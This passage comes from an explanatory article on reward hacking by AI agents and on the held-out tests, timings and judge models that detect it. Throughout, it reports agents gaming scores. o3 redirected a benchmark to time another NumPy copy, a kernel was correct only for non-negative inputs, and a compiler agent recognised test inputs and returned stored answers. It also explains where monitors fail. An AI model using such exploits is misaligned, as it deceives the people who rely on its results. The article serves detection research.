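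| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The rule lowered the average by only about six points, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading because the model recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs.

In the runs that both judges marked as reward hacking, six of the seven agents usually showed that they had noticed the shortcut. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it didn't reduce reward hacking, which occurred in 56.3% of those runs and 55.6% of the others.

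The rates without the rule probably overstate deliberate cheating. The judges also counted solutions that came to rely on a shortcut through ordinary optimisation, and an example in the agents' instructions mentioned predicting from a group's average, which is close to one of the planted shortcuts. The 54.0% rate is harder to excuse, because the rule gave the agents a direct warning about these problems. The agents are older than those Gray Swan tested in December, several of which cheated much less on other tasks.

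Naming a specific cheat may work better than a general warning. In a small earlier experiment, Prasad and colleagues asked a Claude agent to train a language model for a programming test. None of four runs cheated when the rules explicitly banned training on the test data and other specific cheats, while four of five cheated without those rules. The comparison is rough because the runs differed in length and in the model being trained. None of these agents was itself being trained on its score. In CUDA-L1, where a false speedup kept earning rewards, instructions in the prompt did not stop the model from exploiting the timer.

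## Which held-out checks show that a speedup is real?

A held-out check tests a model on queries, data, machines or settings that played no part in computing its training reward. If the model can change settings, the most useful check needs only four timings. The tester runs the old query and the new query, each under the old settings and under the new ones. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

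| | Old settings | New settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old query | 10 s | 4.2 s |
| New query | 9.5 s | 4 s |

The overall speedup is 10 / 4, or 2.5. The new settings alone give 2.38 and the new query alone gives about 1.05, so nearly all the gain came from the settings. The user could keep the old query and copy the settings, and it would run only a fifth of a second slower than with both changes.

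Sometimes a speedup depends on changing both the settings and the query. Suppose the run takes 9.8 seconds with only the new settings, 9.6 with only the rewritten query, and 4 with both. This could happen if the rewrite allows a hash join that is fast only with a higher memory limit. It would then be wrong to credit either change with the whole gain.

The earlier rule for a fair baseline works in both cases. It takes the shorter of the old query's two times, which gives a speedup of 1.05 in the first case and 2.45 in the second.

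The difference between 4.2 and 4 seconds could be timing noise. If single timings vary by 9%, the tester needs about 26 runs of each query to distinguish the two times with reasonable confidence. As in training, each run should start on a new connection.

### A setting missing from the baseline

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta and Stanford, made a similar four-way comparison for GPU kernels. It varied the strictness of the correctness test and one setting in the PyTorch baseline, TF32, which makes recent Nvidia chips do matrix multiplications on faster but slightly less precise hardware. One line of code turns TF32 on, but KernelBench normally leaves it off, so a kernel that uses the faster hardware can beat the baseline without being better written.

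KernelBench draws its random inputs from between 0 and 1, so they are never negative. The stricter test also multiplied them by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. This exposed a GPT-5.5 kernel with a measured speedup of 374× on ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the input had the same shape as the test data, the kernel returned it unchanged, which is correct only if nothing is negative.

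Using both the TF32 baseline and the stricter test reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup across all tasks from 1.43 to 0.88. On tasks that chain several operations, the TF32 baseline alone cut it from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the stricter test lowered it only to 0.85. The stricter test had a larger effect on single operations, where it cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17. Adding the TF32 baseline then reduced it to 0.90.

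None of the seven models tested in May 2026 beat the corrected baseline on average. That baseline is appropriate only if users accept the lower precision of TF32, which Zhang and colleagues consider a negligible loss for neural networks. For a user who needs full precision, the slower baseline is the right comparison, and a kernel that uses TF32 weakens the guarantee of precision.

### The best single setting

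Testing one query at a time can't show whether the model chose its settings for that query or writes the same line every time. To find out, the tester can apply each of the model's favourite settings to every query and compare the best result with the model's own choices. Here are invented times in seconds for four queries:

| Query | Defaults | Nested loops off | `random_page_cost` at 1.1 | Model's choice |
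| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 | 10 | 28 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 40 | 42 | 15 | 15 |
| D | 10 | 60 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 137 | 60 | 42 |

The model's speedup over the defaults is 2.4, but changing one line in the configuration file would save 40 of the 58 seconds that the model saves. Compared with a baseline that includes that change, the model's speedup is 1.43. All of the remaining gain comes from query A, where the model chose a different setting that worked better.

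The tester should choose the single setting on the training queries and then time it on new ones. Otherwise a lucky timing could make the setting look better than it is.

A test that takes less work is to swap the model's choices between queries. If queries A and D exchange settings, the total rises from 42 to 111 seconds, so the choices depend on the query. The model would have shown no skill at choosing settings for individual queries if swapping had made no difference.

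### New queries, data, machines and loads

Each change in the test conditions can reveal some kinds of gaming and miss others:

| What the tester changes | What it can reveal | What can survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | A setting that helps only the training queries | Extra memory that the reward doesn't count |
| Data | A missing join that happened to remove no rows | Work that starts after the timer stops |
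| Machine | A low `random_page_cost` on a server with hard disks | The same timing exploit |
| Number of users | A `work_mem` too large for everyone to use at once | Weaker protection against crashes |
| Settings, back to the defaults | A gain that depends on changed settings | A rewritten query that returns too few rows |

Testing on new queries would expose a model that learned from queries like 16b to always switch off nested loops. Huang and Miao tested SPA on workloads outside its training, changing both the queries and the data.

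Testing on new data needs more care, because a legitimate plan can also become slow when the data changes. The test should therefore give the model the new table statistics and have it write a new answer, unless the aim is to check whether an old answer still works. When testing kernels, Zhang and colleagues similarly changed the input's values but kept its shape, because writing a kernel for one particular shape is a legitimate way to make it fast.

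Testing on another machine helps check settings that describe hardware, but it won't reveal a faulty timer. CUDA-L1's final kernels ran faster on four other types of GPU, which is good evidence only because Li and colleagues had already repaired the timer. The held-out check should use a different timing method from the training reward. For a database, the tester can measure from when the client sends the query until it receives the last row, which would catch a cursor that delays the work.

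A test with many users shows whether the server has enough memory and processors for everyone. The tester can record peak memory even with one user. Zhang and colleagues measured it for kernels and found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch did.

A setting that increases speed everywhere passes most of these checks, even if it is unacceptable. If a model speeds up a payment system by turning off `synchronous_commit`, the system may still run faster with new transactions, new data, another machine and many users. Restoring the default settings removes the gain, but the same would happen with any useful setting, so this check doesn't reveal the problem. To detect lost payments, the tester has to kill the server during the run and count how many confirmed payments remain after it restarts.

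### Fast alone, slow in use

Speeding up one part of a program doesn't always speed up the whole program. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop study from the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, measured how often agents improve the score they can see without improving performance in realistic use. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) later reprinted the study in full.

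The agents used three models from late 2025 and edited each piece of code for up to 100 steps. The models' weights did not change. The researchers then compared the visible score with a held-out result:

| Tasks | Score the agent saw | Held-out result | Visible gain without a held-out gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 43 GPU kernels | Speed of the kernel alone | Training speed of a whole neural network that uses it | 73.8% |
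| 10 algorithm problems | Results on some test cases | Results on the full set | 46.8% |

The problem grew with longer searches. The share of kernel tasks with a visible gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real gain after ten steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100 steps. The study suggests that agents find most of the legitimate improvements early and then increasingly exploit the visible score.

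One exploit it mentions is changing the precision settings for the whole program, though it does not count how often this happened. Others include writing a kernel for only a few input shapes and disabling the calculation of gradients, which a neural network needs in order to learn.

The 73.8% figure probably overstates deliberate gaming. The study counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was at all faster by itself but no faster in the full training run. Suppose a legitimate kernel doubles the speed of an operation that takes up 2% of training time. The whole run gets only about 1% faster, which ordinary timing noise could hide. A kernel with no measurable benefit is still disappointing for the user, whatever the reason.

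Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a different rule in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, a later study from the same company. They ignored kernels that were no more than 2% faster when run alone, and counted the others as reward hacking if they crashed in training or kept less than half their speedup there. By this rule, their starting agent hacked the reward in 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and neural network. The rate was 32% after an automated search had rewritten the agent's code. The two studies also used different models and search lengths, so their rates aren't comparable.

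The database equivalent is to time a whole application as well as the single query. A query that uses several gigabytes of memory may finish sooner but slow other queries by pushing their data out of the cache. Only a test that includes those queries would show the slowdown.

### Asking another model to read the code

Timings can show that a speedup disappears under new conditions, but they may not show why. Some developers therefore ask a language model to read the solution and decide whether it is legitimate.

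*Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025) describes the HackDetector, a system that checks for gaming in GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software. To succeed on GSO, a model's change must pass correctness tests and reach at least 95% of the speedup a human expert achieved. The HackDetector gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's change, the model's change and written criteria for gaming, then takes the majority of several independent verdicts.

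On average, the detector flagged 30% of attempts as reward hacks. Many of these failed the correctness tests, but 18% of all attempts were flagged and passed. For some models, including o3, this share reached 30%. Many of the flagged attempts that passed then failed the 95% speed requirement, leaving 1% to 5% of all attempts that were successful but flagged as hacks.

o3 produced one of the most elaborate examples. It added a file that Python runs automatically at startup, which made the test load a different copy of the NumPy mathematics library. The benchmark then timed that copy instead of the code that o3 was supposed to improve.

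Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a subtler shortcut. Its code had to check whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, because a database-like library can fetch consecutive rows much faster. The code checked only the first, middle and last numbers, so it accepted the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 and returned the wrong rows. The tests missed this because they used consecutive, reversed and random lists, and a random list almost never passes that check. More tests of the same kind would probably have missed it too, but someone reading the code could see the fault at once.

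#### Held-out tests against a judge

A smaller experiment compared the two methods directly. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, with test files the agents could read and edit. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They also had language models judge the solutions, and people reviewed the suspicious ones.

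Three commercial agents produced 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. Seven were reward hacks and three relied on unsound shortcuts. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other solutions used unsound shortcuts but passed every held-out test.

GPT-5 did better as a judge. On the problems with clear instructions and valid tests, it raised one false alarm and missed no known hack. On nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests, it raised two false alarms and missed two hacks. It had not seen the tests, so it could not detect that the agents had written wrong code to match the tests' wrong answers.

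These results fit GSO's fairly well, since in both cases a judge found problems that ordinary tests missed. But *EVILGENIE* tested correctness rather than speed, and its programs were short. Its 308 judged solutions included only 12 confirmed hacks, and people did not review most of the solutions that no method had flagged, so the judge may have missed more hacks than the figures show. Gabor and colleagues also warn that judges do worse on larger codebases.

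#### When the judge is wrong

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce more false alarms than correct flags if gaming is rare. Gabor and colleagues report that a judge that METR used on more complex tasks wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of hacks. If 50 of 1,000 solutions are hacks, a judge with those error rates catches about 42 of them and wrongly flags about 44 honest solutions. If 300 are hacks, it catches about 250 and wrongly flags about 32 honest solutions.

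*FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, deals with this by using rules that take little compute to pick out suspicious runs, then telling the judge that most of them are false alarms. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each judge and type of task, so each judge flags about 5% of honest answers.

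Judges also miss hacks for avoidable reasons. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that judges often accept a hack if the user in the transcript has accepted it. Zhao and colleagues cite a detection rate of only 63% for GPT-5.2 on that benchmark.

Having an agent check its own work doesn't reliably reduce reward hacking. The workshop study tested a version in which agents looked back for signs of reward hacking each time their score improved. Reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on algorithm problems.

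For database settings, a judge works best alongside timings. It can detect a `set_config` call or a cursor, and identify a setting that weakens crash protection. But it can't measure by reading how much of a speedup came from the new settings, which the four timings measure directly.

#### A second agent during the search

Reviewing solutions during the search can keep later attempts from building on a cheat. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, built this review into a system called Vesper. A second agent reads each new program, and the search does not build on any that it flags.

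The Vesper tests used a geometry problem, so the results concern gaming a score in general rather than running time. The task was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 and maximize the sum of their radii. The best known results are about 2.636. Without a reviewer, the stronger of two models produced programs with scores above ten billion.

The reviewer flagged none of the weaker model's programs and between 7.8% and 16.6% of the stronger model's, depending on whether the stronger model could consult a database of earlier attempts. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models need more checking, but two models are too few to establish a trend. They also did not measure the reviewer's errors.

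The review did not clearly improve the final result. When the researchers replaced the reviewer with a rule that discarded every score above 3, the stronger model's best valid score was still 2.63599. The weaker model did slightly worse with the reviewer than with the rule, perhaps because the reviews used up part of a fixed budget. Each version ran only twice, so chance could explain the small differences.

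A database tester can set a similar limit on believable times. In the earlier hard-disk example, the full scan can't finish in less than half a second with empty caches. A shorter time means that the query skipped some work, found the data somewhere else or ran partly outside the timed period. The limit won't catch smaller false gains, but checking it takes almost no effort.

### Benchmarks that models already know

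Held-out queries should be new to the model, but many researchers test on public benchmarks that have been online for years. In the talk that compared tuning tools, Pavlo warned that language models have already learned to optimise queries from TPC-H, TPC-DS, the Join Order Benchmark, DSB and ClickBench. Test material has got into the models' training data, which is called contamination.

Renaming the tables and columns in a benchmark query doesn't reliably hide which query it is. Pavlo showed a disguised version of query 13a from the Join Order Benchmark, which looks up the ratings and release dates of German films. Tables such as `title` and `movie_info` were renamed `alpha` and `zeta`, the columns had meaningless names, and function calls replaced the search terms. But the query still joined nine tables through the same 11 conditions, which can be enough to identify it.

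When a model remembers a good plan, the query really does run faster, so the model isn't gaming the measurement. But the speedup is weak evidence of how well the model will do on queries it has never seen. Neither the four timings nor a better timer can detect this problem.

The warning applies to much of the evidence on databases. SEFRQO trained on the Join Order Benchmark, and *E3-Rewrite* and *LASER* both used DSB. SPA left DSB out of its reinforcement learning, but its underlying language model may have seen those queries earlier. Pavlo gives an example of the problem but doesn't estimate how much it inflates results.

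Researchers have begun to measure contamination for ordinary data tables. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) asks models to complete or recognise rows from public datasets and altered versions of them, then compares their answers with those of simple non-AI methods. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) studies data cleaning by putting the same kinds of error into records with different names.

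A held-out check for database queries could keep a well-known query but change the data so that its usual plan becomes slow. For example, the tester could make German films common instead of rare. A model that reads the new statistics should choose another join order, while one that relies on memory may repeat the old plan.

### When a held-out check stops being held out

Developers can also spoil a check by using it too often. Suppose they save 16 versions of a model during training and release the one that scores best on the held-out queries. Even though the model was never trained on those queries, that score is probably too high because developers used it to choose the version. The same bias occurs when someone picks the fastest of 16 timings.

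Srikanth and colleagues ran a search for a better research agent that tried 99 rewrites and kept a rewrite only if it raised the score on hidden data. That score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, but they acknowledge that the rise can't show whether the gains extend beyond the tasks used for selection. They therefore tested the agents on four other benchmarks that the search had not used. The final agent beat the original on all four, which is much better evidence that the gains extend to other tasks.

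When the test is weak, selection can favour a worse program. In one *SpecBench* task, an agent had to write a C compiler. It first wrote a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. Later it wrote a program that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored answers. The search counted only the visible score, so it selected this second program, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

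Adding harder tests to the visible set helps only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on a task to build an SQL database. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points.

A trainer can also put the settings check's four timings into the reward, but then needs other evidence that the model hasn't learned to game them, such as its results on queries that users send after training ends. If the team uses each batch of queries for one final test and then replaces it, neither memorization nor repeated selection can have affected the result.
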